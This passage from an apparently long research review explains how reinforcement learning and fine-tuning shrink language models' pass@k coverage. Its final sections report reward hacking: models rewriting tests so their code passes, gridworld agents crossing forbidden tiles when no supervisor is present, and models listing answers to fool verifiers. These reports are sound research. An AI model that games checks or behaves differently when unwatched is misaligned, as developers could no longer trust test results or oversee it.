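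Now suppose the success rate on the second problem fell to 0.1% instead of zero. Pass@64 would be about 53%, hardly different from before. Yet with 5,000 attempts the model would solve the second problem more than 99% of the time. A drop in pass@64 shows that solutions have become too rare to turn up in 64 attempts, but the model may still be able to produce them.

Training never removes a solution completely, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero, but the sampling settings used in evaluation can. Yue and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95, which means that each token was drawn only from the most likely ones, as many as it takes to reach 95% of the probability. If the model gives an algebraic opening a probability of 0.98 and a geometric one 0.02, the algebraic opening alone passes 95%, so the geometric one never appears, however many attempts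 the model gets. This cut-off excludes more of what a policy could produce when training has concentrated it on a few options than when it is broad, so part of the measured loss could come from the sampling settings.

Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, which on one benchmark meant a temperature of 0.9 instead of 0.6. The trained model then solved slightly more problems over many attempts, but still fewer than the base model. Low entropy therefore doesn't fully explain the lost coverage, and a user can't fully restore it by raising the temperature. A higher temperature spreads probability over all the alternatives, including useless ones. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAEC*, make a similar point about training methods that raise entropy uniformly, since many tokens in a solution are formatting or connecting words with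 little influence on how it continues.

Yue and colleagues also looked at which problems the models solved. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one part of a programming benchmark, a trained model failed on four of the 23 problems its starting model had solved, but solved one that the starting model had not. They conclude from results like these that RLVR makes existing solutions easier to sample and doesn't create new ones.

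They also tried to show directly that the trained model's solutions were already available in the base model, using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. Under the base model, the trained model's solutions had perplexity no higher than that of the base model's own most typical solutions. But they checked only two AIME problems, with 16 responses from each model. The result shows that training can work by promoting solutions the base model could already produce, but it can't rule out that the trained model found something new on other problems.

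### Do updates on solved problems cause the decline?

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the fall in average coverage hides real gains, and that most of the harm comes from continued training on problems the model can already solve.

Their argument starts from the formula for pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, a small increase in $p$ raises its pass@k at the rate

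$$k\,(1-p)^{k-1}$$

With $k = 256$ and $p = 1/8$, this is practically zero, because a model that succeeds once in eight attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once in 256. Yuan and colleagues therefore argue that once one of the usual 8 or 16 rollouts succeeds, further training on that problem can't noticeably raise its pass@256. The updates still concentrate probability on the solutions the model samples most, as in the example with methods A and B, which Yuan and colleagues call overtraining.

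However, one success in eight attempts doesn't show that $p$ is 1/8. A problem with a success rate of 0.2% would also occasionally produce a success, and its pass@256 is only about 40%. The formula also leaves out transfer between problems. Practice on problems a model can already solve might help it with harder ones.

Their measurements support at least part of the argument. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the 7,500 or so problems of the MATH training set. By the end, the share of problems that the model solved in at least seven of its eight rollouts had risen from 16.0% to 64.3%. Between the fifth pass and the last, average single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) on two harder benchmarks, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench, rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while average coverage (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

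Yuan and colleagues tested which updates were responsible by training separate models, each of which learned only from problems with a particular number of successes in eight rollouts (zero, one, four or eight). The model that learned only from problems with no successes had a higher pass@256 than the base model on both benchmarks. Coverage tended to be lower in models that learned from problems with more successes. This is stronger evidence than the formula because it compares the effects of different updates directly.

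Whether the first model learned anything new is less clear. It may still be able to solve a problem that it failed in all eight rollouts. If its success rate is 5%, eight rollouts all fail about two thirds of the time, but 256 attempts will almost certainly include a success. The training also contained no correct solutions to imitate. Yuan and colleagues gave every failure a fixed reward of −1, which could only push the model away from wrong attempts. Training may have only made it easier to sample rare correct solutions that the model could already produce.

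### Training where coverage can still grow

Yuan and colleagues turned this analysis into a training method called Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG). It starts by treating all values of $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $m$ successes in $n$ rollouts, it updates this assumption by Bayes' rule and calculates how much a small increase in $p$ could be expected to raise pass@k:

$$u(m) = k\prod_{j=1}^{k-1}\frac{n-m+j}{n+1+j}$$

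This accounts for the uncertainty that the simpler argument ignores. For eight rollouts and $k = 256$, the value is about 8.73 for a problem with no successes, 0.27 after one success, and below 0.01 after two or more. BBG weights each problem's update by $u(m)$ and drops the problem if the value is too small. In their main experiments, Yuan and colleagues set $k$ to 16 instead of 256, so the weights decrease more slowly as successes increase. The formula implies that the model then trains only on problems with at most three successes out of eight.

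The table compares the base model with BBG and, where reported, with the ordinary method that had the worst coverage. The BBG runs also used an existing technique that reduces the weight of successes, so the results don't measure the effect of the gating alone.

| Benchmark | Base model, pass@1 / pass@256 | BBG, pass@1 / pass@256 | Lowest pass@256 among ordinary methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% / 96.2% | 75.6% / 96.6% | 92.0% |
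| OlympiadBench | 28.5% / 78.5% | 37.1% / 78.5% | 68.7% |
| MinervaMath | 24.4% / 80.9% | 37.1% / 81.1% | 72.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% / 53.3% | 9.9% / 63.3% | 46.7% |

On three of the four benchmarks, BBG kept coverage within half a point of the base model's. It prevented losses there but added almost no newly solvable problems. The 10-point gain on AIME 2025 represents only three more problems, because the competition has 30. BBG's single-attempt accuracy was also somewhat lower than that of the best alternative on each benchmark.

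Stopping training earlier recovers part of the lost coverage. With the weighting technique but no gating, stopping after five passes instead of 20 raised pass@256 on MinervaMath from 77.9% to 79.4%, but lowered pass@1 by nearly three points. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that all their results come from one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters.

### How a rare solution could vanish before training finds it

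*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) offers an explanation of how updates on solved problems could harm other problems. It focuses on "boundary" problems, which the base model solves in roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts. Zhou uses the term "pass@k inversion" for the combination of rising pass@1 and falling coverage.

The account treats a model's attempts at a problem as a mixture of correct ones, with total probability $w$, and incorrect ones, with probability $1-w$. Training on the exact expected reward would always make the correct attempts more likely, however rare they were. But training samples only a few rollouts at a time, and updates from other problems, which change the same parameters, can make correct attempts even rarer before one is sampled. Training may then never reinforce them, and the policy settles on incorrect attempts.

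Zhou assumes that the outcome depends on a threshold. Above it, the model ends up making only correct attempts and its pass@k for that problem goes to 100%, while below it the model makes only incorrect attempts and pass@k goes to zero. This assumption directly implies that boundary problems account for the lost coverage, but Zhou acknowledges that the proof doesn't show that GRPO behaves this way.

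The experiments compare ordinary GRPO with Per-Problem Base Anchoring, which first draws eight attempts at each problem from the base model. If any attempt succeeds, the problem gets normal GRPO training. Otherwise, a penalty holds the model close to the base model's behaviour on that problem. Zhou reports that across three training runs of Qwen2.5-7B, pass@256 averaged 73.0% with anchoring and 68.3% without, compared with 69.1% for the base model. Average pass@1 was also higher with anchoring, at 29.0% against 25.1%.

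These numbers need independent confirmation. On two benchmarks, Zhou's pass@1 and pass@256 scores for the base model and one GRPO run match those published by Yue and colleagues to the first decimal place, although the training settings differ. Separate training runs would rarely agree so exactly. Zhou also reports that GRPO lost an average of 654 boundary problems that the base model could solve, but only 201 problems in total, which should include the boundary ones. The mechanism is plausible, but the experiments currently add little reliable support for it.

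Zhou's mechanism and the overtraining argument fit together, because updates on solved problems could cause the drift that makes rare solutions on other problems even rarer. BBG would then protect those solutions by removing much of the drift, and anchoring would do so by resisting it. But BBG gives problems with no observed success the most weight in training, whereas anchoring preserves the model's behaviour on them. Comparing the two methods on the same model would help show whether coverage benefits more from pushing a model away from its failures or from preserving its behaviour.

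### Can training also add solutions?

Yuan and colleagues took the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts and retested them during training. A "non-trivial fraction" became solvable, mostly early in training, including on a benchmark outside the training set. Over time, the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems, so total coverage fell. Ordinary RLVR can therefore make some previously unsolved problems solvable even while it narrows the overall range of problems the model can solve.

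But a model can fail 256 times on a problem it sometimes solves. If its success rate is 0.1%, it has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256 even if the model hasn't changed. Some of the apparent gains and losses will be due to this chance variation, which Yuan and colleagues also analysed. Even a gain that isn't due to chance could mean that a very rare solution became common enough to observe, which would still be useful but wouldn't be a new method.

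NVIDIA has claimed larger gains from Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL), a method introduced in 2025 that extends training to many more steps. NVIDIA's post about a later method, *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, describes ProRL as evidence that extra steps could expand what a model can solve. Extra steps had the opposite effect in Yue and colleagues' experiment, so the length of training can't be the whole explanation for lost coverage. After thousands of steps, ProRL's gains also shrank, and performance stopped improving or got worse. Even if coverage rises overall, some individual solutions may still have become rarer.

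The evidence that more exploration would fix this narrowing is mixed. When Yue and colleagues increased the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32, which should make rare successes easier to find, coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. They stopped this run after 220 steps because it needed so much compute, so we don't know what a longer run would do. Adding a mild penalty for departing from the base model left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

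Training on solutions from outside the model has a clearer effect. Yue and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved considerably more problems, at every number of attempts, after training on worked solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Supervised fine-tuning can reduce coverage too, but here the teacher's solutions included methods that the student rarely or never used. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses repeated sampling to find problems near or beyond the limit of what a model can solve, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning to consolidate what it has learned. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 above the base model's in the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. The teacher supplied the new reasoning patterns, so the result leaves open whether a model could have found them through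 its own exploration.

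## How do models come to choose a method by irrelevant cues?

Coverage can also fall during supervised fine-tuning, which involves no rewards or rollouts, so Nguyen and colleagues looked for a cause in the written solutions.

One hypothesis is that a model picks up spurious cues at decision points because written solutions seldom explain why the author chose a path, and leave out the failed attempts that would show what was wrong with the others. The model then puts most of its probability on whichever path the cue favours and rarely chooses the others.

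### A choice between two branches

Nguyen and colleagues tested this on simple algebra problems, such as finding $x$ from these equations:

$$n=10,\quad m=n+12,\quad k=m+3,\quad h=k+4,\quad l=n+19,\quad j=l+17,\quad x=j+2$$

Two chains of equations start at $n$. One leads through $m$ and $k$ to $h$, and the other through $l$ and $j$ to $x$. To find $x$, a solver starting at $n$ has to choose $l$ over $m$. The equations determine this choice, because $x$ depends on $j$ and $j$ depends on $l$, but the solver has to trace these dependencies before writing the first line.

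They fine-tuned separate copies of each model on three kinds of solution.

| Kind of solution | How it solves the example |
|---|---|
| Forward | $l = 29$, then $j = 46$, then $x = 48$ |
| Reversed | $x = j + 2 = l + 19 = n + 38 = 48$ |
| Forward with a stated reason | $x$ depends on $j$ and $l$, so choose branch $l$; then $l = 29$, $j = 46$, $x = 48$ |

The reversed solution has no decision point, because only one equation defines each variable. The problems in the experiment had two chains of ten steps. Two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and EvoLM-1B, were trained for 16 passes over 6,400 problems and then tested on 1,000 new ones.

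With reversed solutions, both models soon solved nearly every problem and kept doing so however long they were trained. With forward solutions, pass@1 rose steadily, but pass@k for larger $k$ rose at first and then fell, with bigger falls for larger $k$. Adding the stated reason prevented the fall. Between one and sixteen training passes, Qwen's pass@1 then rose from 74% to 93% and its pass@32 from 99% to 100%, while EvoLM's pass@1 rose from 32% to 80% and its pass@32 from 94% to 100%.

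Nguyen and colleagues added the stated reason to check whether reversed solutions help only because of their direction. This check is only partial, because the reason also lists the variables backwards from the target. By the time the model names a branch, it has already found it through a series of easy steps. The result therefore supports the slightly narrower claim that a model can learn to choose a branch when the solution writes out the steps that determine the choice. A reason that only asserted that $l$ was the right branch would presumably not help.

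The forward-trained model's confidence, measured as the probability it gave to its preferred branch, rose sharply during training. By the end it was high whether the branch was right or wrong. Listing the same equations in a different order, for example with $m = n + 12$ before $n = 10$, could change both the model's confidence and its choice of branch. The order doesn't affect the answer, so the model was relying at least partly on a spurious cue.

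### Why the model doesn't learn the right rule

The models could learn to trace a chain backwards, since they did so with reversed solutions. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) had already offered an explanation of why forward solutions don't teach this. They used a similar task, which inspired the algebra problems.

Their task uses what they call a path-star graph, in which several paths of equal length lead out from a central node. The model gets a shuffled list of the connections, the start and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write out the path to the goal. Suppose the connections are 7→3, 3→9, 7→5 and 5→2, the start is 7 and the goal is 2. The right answer is 7, 5, 2.

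Fine-tuning trains the model to predict each node given the correct nodes before it. To predict the 2, the model only has to find the connection that begins with 5. This works for every node except the first one after the start, because several connections begin with the start node, 7. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary movements.

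Once the model has learned the trick, only the first choice still provides a useful training signal. To get that choice right, the model must trace the whole path back from the goal, and it gets no credit for tracing part of it. With ten steps and five possible operations at each step, there are nearly ten million combinations, and only one is right. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, learning time grows exponentially with the number of steps.

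Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small Transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture, on 200,000 graphs until each model made no errors on them. On new graphs with $d$ paths, the models found the right path about $1/d$ of the time, which is no better than guessing. When they placed a model on a random path, it nearly always followed that path to the end, whether or not the goal was there. Training on reversed paths greatly improved performance, as it later did in the algebra problems.

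Researchers disagree about how far this failure extends. Frydenlund (2025) showed in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* that small models can learn the task after modest changes to training, such as hiding some of the earlier nodes. If the model can't see the previous node, it has to trace several steps back from the goal, which is practice for making the first choice. These changes worked less well on larger graphs. In an online *FAQ* about the original paper, Nagarajan accepts that such a striking failure requires paths that don't branch again, and expects a model trained on paths of varied lengths to solve the task. Shorter paths would presumably teach it the first few steps of the search.

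So the prompt can contain everything needed for the right choice while the training solutions still fail to teach the model to use it.

### How guessing turns into overconfidence

Failing to learn the right rule doesn't by itself reduce coverage. Suppose a model does all the arithmetic correctly but can't tell which of two branches is right. If it picks each branch half the time, its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@8 is $1 - 0.5^8$, or 99.6%. If an irrelevant cue makes it almost certain of one branch, and that branch is right on half the problems, its pass@1 is still 50%, but its pass@8 is only slightly above 50% because repeated attempts nearly always take the same branch.

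Fine-tuning penalises this kind of overconfidence on problems the model hasn't seen. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. An even guess between two branches gets a penalty of 0.69, while 99% confidence in a branch that is right half the time gets an average penalty of 2.31.

On repeated problems, however, the model can lower its penalty by memorising which branch was right for each one, using any feature that distinguishes them. On a new problem, the model could still choose confidently based on those features, but it would be right only by chance. This would explain why coverage on the algebra problems fell only later in training, although Nguyen and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

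Decision points may reduce coverage only when a model trains repeatedly on a limited set of them. Frydenlund's experiments provide some indirect support for this. They generated new graphs throughout training, so the models had no fixed set to memorise, and a model that failed to learn the right choice gave equal probability to every path from the start node. However, the tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison.

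### The same mix of methods, arranged differently

Often more than one method works. Nguyen and colleagues studied such a case using GSM8K problems, which can be solved in prose or with a short Python program. They created two training sets, each with equal numbers of prose and Python solutions. In one, each problem came with only one solution, while in the other, every problem came with both.

When each problem had only one kind of solution, pass@1 on new problems kept rising, while pass@k at large $k$ rose and then fell sharply. The model began answering some new problems almost entirely in code and others almost entirely in prose. When every problem had both kinds of solution, the model kept using a mixture, and pass@k at large $k$ fell only slightly. Nguyen and colleagues found this with models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters and again with Olmo-3-7B, which is from a different model family.

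Losing the mixture of methods matters when only one of them works on a particular problem. Suppose a program solves a problem in 60% of attempts and prose never solves it. A model that writes programs half the time has a pass@8 of 94%, but one that writes them 1% of the time has a pass@8 of about 5%.

When a problem has only one solution, the model can link the details of the question to a format. When the same question has both solutions attached, those details no longer predict the format, and the model does best to assign each format a probability of one half. Exploration had a similar effect on the agent in the coloured cross, which saw every background colour with every move. Here the dataset provides the variety, so the model doesn't have to explore. But the test problems were of the same kind as the training problems, so the experiment doesn't show whether the more balanced model would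 cope better with unfamiliar tasks.

### How much depends on the first word

Nguyen and colleagues also studied three small models that another developer, DeepSeek, had made by distillation, which means fine-tuning a model on the outputs of a larger one. The training data mixed outputs from DeepSeek-V3, which usually reasons straight through a problem, with outputs from DeepSeek-R1, which often goes back to check its work. The distilled models therefore had to choose between two styles of reasoning.

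The first word of the reasoning strongly influenced the choice of method. Nguyen and colleagues made the models begin with a particular word, such as "Okay", "Let" or "To", and then continue normally. "Okay" and "Alright" led to longer reasoning with more checking, and generally to better results in mathematics. Across four mathematics benchmarks, changing the first word altered accuracy by up to 20% and response length by a factor of up to 5.8.

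The effect was larger on counterfactual arithmetic, which here means sums in an unusual number base. Asked to add 66 and 50 in base 7, the 8-billion-parameter model began with "First" and wrongly answered 116. When it had to begin with "Okay", it checked its working and reached the right answer, 146. Openings that led to more checking improved accuracy by up to 60% over a set of such problems.

Longer reasoning could make answers to simple factual questions worse. A 1.5-billion-parameter model correctly named Athens as the capital of Greece when its response began with "The", but when it began with "Okay", the model reasoned long and confusedly before answering Thessaloniki. By default, the models tended to reason too briefly about the arithmetic and too long about the capitals. This mismatch doesn't show which cue determined their reasoning style.

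Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Opening* that the first word of a solution keeps influencing these models long after they have written it. The researchers changed only the first word of a partly written solution, kept the next 199 tokens, and let the model continue. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, replacing "Okay" or "Alright" with "To" shortened the remaining reasoning on GSM8K problems from an average of 1,461 tokens to 419. Accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%, so much of the longer reasoning was unnecessary on these easy problems.

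Liu and colleagues then stopped the model from using the first word at the few later positions where that word most affected the next token. This reduced the difference in length between solutions beginning "First" and "Okay" by 51% to 96%, depending on the model and benchmark. So the first word influences later choices directly, as well as through the text that follows it.

A model's strong preference for one opening need not mean that the opening gives much better results. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K. The model's most likely first token had an average probability of 65%, and its 20th most likely about one in 77,000. Yet the model solved 87.7% of problems when it had to start with the most likely token and 85.4% when it had to start with the 20th. Kim and No found a similar mismatch between probability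 and accuracy in models of up to 72 billion parameters. The opening affected accuracy more in the distilled models, perhaps because those models had learned two styles of reasoning and the opening determines which one they use.

### Can different openings recover lost methods?

If a model can still use a method but rarely starts it, changing the opening might bring the method back. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B and EvoLM-1B models fine-tuned on mathematics. For each attempt, they chose the first token at random from the eight most likely and let the model continue normally. Early in training, this did about as well as ordinary sampling. Later, when ordinary sampling had lost coverage, choosing the first token at random achieved substantially higher pass@k.

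Since this required no further training, the model must still have been able to produce at least some of the solutions it seemed to have lost. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning suppresses alternative methods without erasing them. But the recovery was only partial, and solving more problems doesn't directly show which methods came back.

They also compared the remedy with raising the temperature. The table gives results on GSM8K early and late in training.

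| Model and training pass | Measure | Eight likeliest first tokens | Temperature 1.3 | Temperature 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, pass 2 | pass@8 | 74% | 68% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, pass 8 | pass@8 | 73% | 72% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, pass 8 | pass@64 | 91% | 90% | 91% |
| EvoLM-1B, pass 2 | pass@8 | 41% | 33% | 15% |
| EvoLM-1B, pass 8 | pass@8 | 48% | 46% | 42% |
| EvoLM-1B, pass 8 | pass@64 | 79% | 80% | 76% |

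Varying the first token was clearly better early in training. By the eighth pass, when there was the most lost coverage to recover, a temperature of 1.3 did almost as well. Nguyen and colleagues argue that varying the first token does more than add randomness, but these late results barely support that.

Kim and No used the same idea during reinforcement learning. Their method, REFT, picks four first tokens at random from the model's twenty most likely and divides the rollouts for each problem equally among them. They argue that a higher temperature couldn't do this. Even at a temperature of 2, a group of eight rollouts would include the twentieth most likely first token only about 1.4% of the time.

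REFT raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average pass@1 on four mathematics benchmarks to 43.8%, from 37.6% with ordinary GRPO, and its average pass@64 to 71.5%, from 69.0%. Most of the pass@1 gain comes from eight more correct answers on three competitions with only about a hundred problems in total. However, Kim and No report that their main gains held across three training runs, and they also found improvements in code generation.

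GRPO gives the first token the same credit as the rest of a successful rollout, so a common opening becomes still more common. Removing that credit without changing the sampling made little difference. REFT left fewer groups with no correct rollout as training went on. Its benefit therefore seems to come from getting the model to try solutions it would otherwise have missed.

### When a planted cue does harm

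*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) tested spurious cues more directly by adding them to either 10% or 90% of the training examples. The study used Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and compared SFT with two methods that also learn from bad answers. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains on individual answers labelled good or bad.

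The table shows the average accuracy of the three models on five of the nine training sets. In each cell, the first number is the accuracy when 10% of examples have the cue, and the second is the accuracy when 90% do.

| Task and planted cue | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: good answers contain certain common words | 55% → 57% | 78% → 78% | 80% → 81% |
| Mathematics: all correct answers are between 1 and 5 | 54% → 64% | 79% → 78% | 80% → 75% |
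| Questions about a passage: good answers contain a date | 40% → 42% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 32% |
| Questions about a passage: good answers come from its last 70% | 44% → 32% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 29% |
| Questions about a passage: every good answer is "no answer" | 47% → 11% | 31% → 28% | 31% → 20% |

Some strong cues did almost no damage. A model that responds to a cue by adding a common word to its solution can still solve the problem, but one that learns to write "no answer" skips the solution altogether. A cue's effect therefore depends on how the model responds to it, as well as on how often the cue appears in training.

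Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO can be more robust in mathematics, while SFT does better on questions about a passage. But they trained the SFT models for three passes instead of one, and with a learning rate four to seven times as high. DPO and KTO may have been more stable only because they changed the models less, so the comparison can't show whether learning from bad answers protects a model from spurious cues.

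### Is the fault in exploration or in the data?

In the SFT experiments, where the models did no exploring, the cause lies in the data and how training uses it. Changing only the written solutions prevented most of the loss of coverage.

Reinforcement learning could in principle provide the missing information, since a model that tries both branches can find out which one works. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by applying GRPO to models trained for one epoch on either forward or reversed solutions. Coverage fell during GRPO for the model trained on forward solutions but not for the one trained on reversed solutions. They take this as evidence that decision points matter under RLVR too, but the comparison may exaggerate their importance. If the model trained on reversed solutions already solved nearly every problem, most groups of rollouts would contain only successes, and GRPO would change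 the model little.

The fall after training on forward solutions still suggests that trying the branches isn't enough. A reward or a written forward solution shows which branch worked, but not how to recognise the right one on the next problem. To learn the general rule, the model would have to produce a rollout that traces the equations back from $x$ before choosing. Such rollouts would succeed more often than guesses, so reinforcement learning should make them more common. But a model that has learned from forward solutions to name a branch in its first line may almost never produce one. It could keep switching between $m$ and $l$, and solve almost every problem within a few attempts, without ever tracing the equations back.

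## When does training settle on a shortcut that the reward accepts?

A verifier usually checks only part of what a developer wants. A program can pass the available tests and still fail on inputs that the tests leave out, and training then rewards it as if it worked. When a model learns to exploit such a gap, researchers call it reward hacking. The CoinRun agent had only one route to its reward, but a model that exploits a weak test could also have earned the reward by writing a program that works. Which of the two training settles on therefore depends partly on how often the model tries each.

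### How a shortcut crowds out the intended solution

Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 20% of its rollouts, solves the problem as intended in 1%, and fails in the rest. The verifier accepts both the shortcut and the intended solution. A group of eight rollouts contains at least one shortcut 83% of the time but an intended solution only 8% of the time, so training will probably reward the shortcut first.

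The table shows what happens next on average, using the same policy-gradient equation as the example with methods A, B and C.

| Failures | Shortcut | Intended solution | Chance of an intended solution in eight rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 20% | 1.0% | 8% |
| 50% | 49% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 10% | 89% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 1% | 99% | 0.3% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.09% | 0.7% |

Like method B, the intended solution gains a little probability at first, then loses out to the more likely shortcut, even though the verifier never rejects the intended solution.

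Once the model has settled on a shortcut that the reward accepts, finding the intended solution makes little difference. If a group contains seven shortcuts and one intended solution, and all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and training doesn't favour the intended solution. If the shortcut earns more, training moves the model back to it. More exploration can reliably help the model learn the intended solution only if that solution earns more than the shortcut.

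Training can settle on a shortcut that the model can't carry out at first. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models could earn the reward by rewriting the tests for their code. Their early attempts failed, and they went back to solving the problems legitimately for a while. With continued sampling, they learned to rewrite the tests successfully, and the shortcut became dominant.

### Gridworlds with an observed and a hidden reward

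In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) looked for this kind of lock-in using a text version of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small games from 2017. The model reads the grid as text and moves up, down, left or right. In some of the games, the model receives an observed reward, while a hidden reward measures whether it behaved as the designers intended.

In the game Absent Supervisor, the shortest route to the goal crosses a tile that the agent should always avoid, but the agent loses observed reward for crossing it only when a supervisor is present. Boat Race is a small game similar to the boat-racing game described earlier. The agent should complete laps of a track, but it earns observed reward for entering certain tiles in the right direction, so it can earn it by stepping on and off a single tile instead.

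Several existing models took these shortcuts without any training on the games. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points of observed reward in Absent Supervisor but only 13.4 of hidden reward, and in Boat Race it moved back and forth in the loop. The prompts didn't state the aim of the games, which explains some of this behaviour. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward in Boat Race rose from −9.1 to 22.0. But Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached 48.4 without the instruction.

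They then trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on the observed reward, using GRPO. Before training, all four scored near the floor, without the gap between observed and hidden reward that appeared later. In Absent Supervisor, observed reward rose sharply for the two smaller models while hidden reward stayed near zero. Two of the three 7-billion-parameter runs reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10, and the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 observed and 25 hidden. In Boat Race, the two larger models earned an observed reward of about 22 and almost no hidden reward. The 14-billion-parameter runs on these two games stopped before converging.

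Çağatan and Zhao attribute the gap to a failure of exploration. In their account, a language model can already read the grid and head for the nearest reward, so it locks into a rewarding strategy before it finds the safe one. They tried several remedies:

- A prompt that asked the model to consider unvisited areas, and to question whether the obvious move was best, produced more exploration at first in Absent Supervisor. The model still settled on the shortcut once it had found it.
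- Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two made no difference.
- GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares individual moves made from the same position, led to the same strategies.
- A small reward for higher entropy (a coefficient of 0.01) changed nothing, while one ten times as large made the model's output incoherent. They report no values in between.

These failures are evidence against a simple exploration remedy, but they are not surprising in Absent Supervisor. When the supervisor is away, the shortcut earns more observed reward than the safe route, so a model that tried both would still learn to take the shortcut. Much the same may be true of Boat Race. Çağatan and Zhao put the maximum observed reward at about 50, but Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps and had a near-maximal hidden reward, earned only 24.1, about two points more than the models stuck in the loop.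 Even if training had sampled a full lap, the observed reward would have given GRPO little basis for favouring it.

A third game, Island Navigation, is a better test of exploration because its observed reward matches what the designers want. The agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water. All the models up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water, apparently mistaking it for the goal. Every step loses a point, so ending the episode quickly this way loses fewer points than wandering around. But reaching the goal earns about 45 points, so training would strongly reinforce that route if a model found it, and one run of the 14-billion-parameter model did.

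The entropy bonus didn't help in Island Navigation either, which is stronger evidence against it than its failure in the other two games. Çağatan and Zhao suggest that the bonus varies individual tokens, while the agent needs to commit to a different route for many steps. Their groups also contained only four rollouts, so a rare successful route had fewer chances to appear than in the usual groups of 8 or 16.

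### Three possible causes

A model can settle on a shortcut for at least three reasons. A faulty verifier may reward the shortcut at least as much as the intended solution. The base model may already favour the shortcut, so training starts from that preference. Training may also sample too few alternatives to find a solution that earns more reward.

The causes can combine, as they do in the example with the 20% shortcut, but experiments can separate them. Researchers can test for the first cause by training the same model with a better verifier, and for the second by comparing the model's shortcuts before and after training. To test for the third, they can check whether the model still settles on the shortcut when its rollouts regularly include the intended solution.

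Absent Supervisor and Boat Race have faulty rewards, so failures in them can't be attributed to a lack of exploration alone. Island Navigation has no faulty reward and comes closest to isolating the effect of exploration, although the models' confusion of water with the goal also contributed to the failures there. The comparison with the base models shows that training produced the gap between observed and hidden reward. It is weaker evidence that the base models had no preference for the shortcut, because a model that seldom reaches the goal gives little evidence of which route it prefers.

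### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) isolated the verifier's role more cleanly in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. They gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that separates eastbound from westbound trains. In their simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". A model can also answer "train0 goes east, train1 goes west", which contains no rule. A verifier that only checks the direction of each listed train accepts both answers.

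To tell them apart, Helff and colleagues check each answer a second time after renaming the objects. In the example, train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2, and the cars get new names too, but the colours and directions stay the same. The renamed task is logically equivalent to the original, and t1 has a red car and goes east, so the real rule still works. The list fails because it doesn't include t1 or t2. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails the renamed one.

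The method needs only the model's answer, so it works on commercial models whose parameters and reasoning are secret. It also detects lists written as rules. In one case, GPT-5 wrote that a train goes east if it contains any of several individually named cars.

The table shows how many shortcuts some of the models took on 250 tasks at each of four levels of difficulty. The last column gives the share of hard tasks that each model solved with a rule that still worked after renaming.

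| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| Olmo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |

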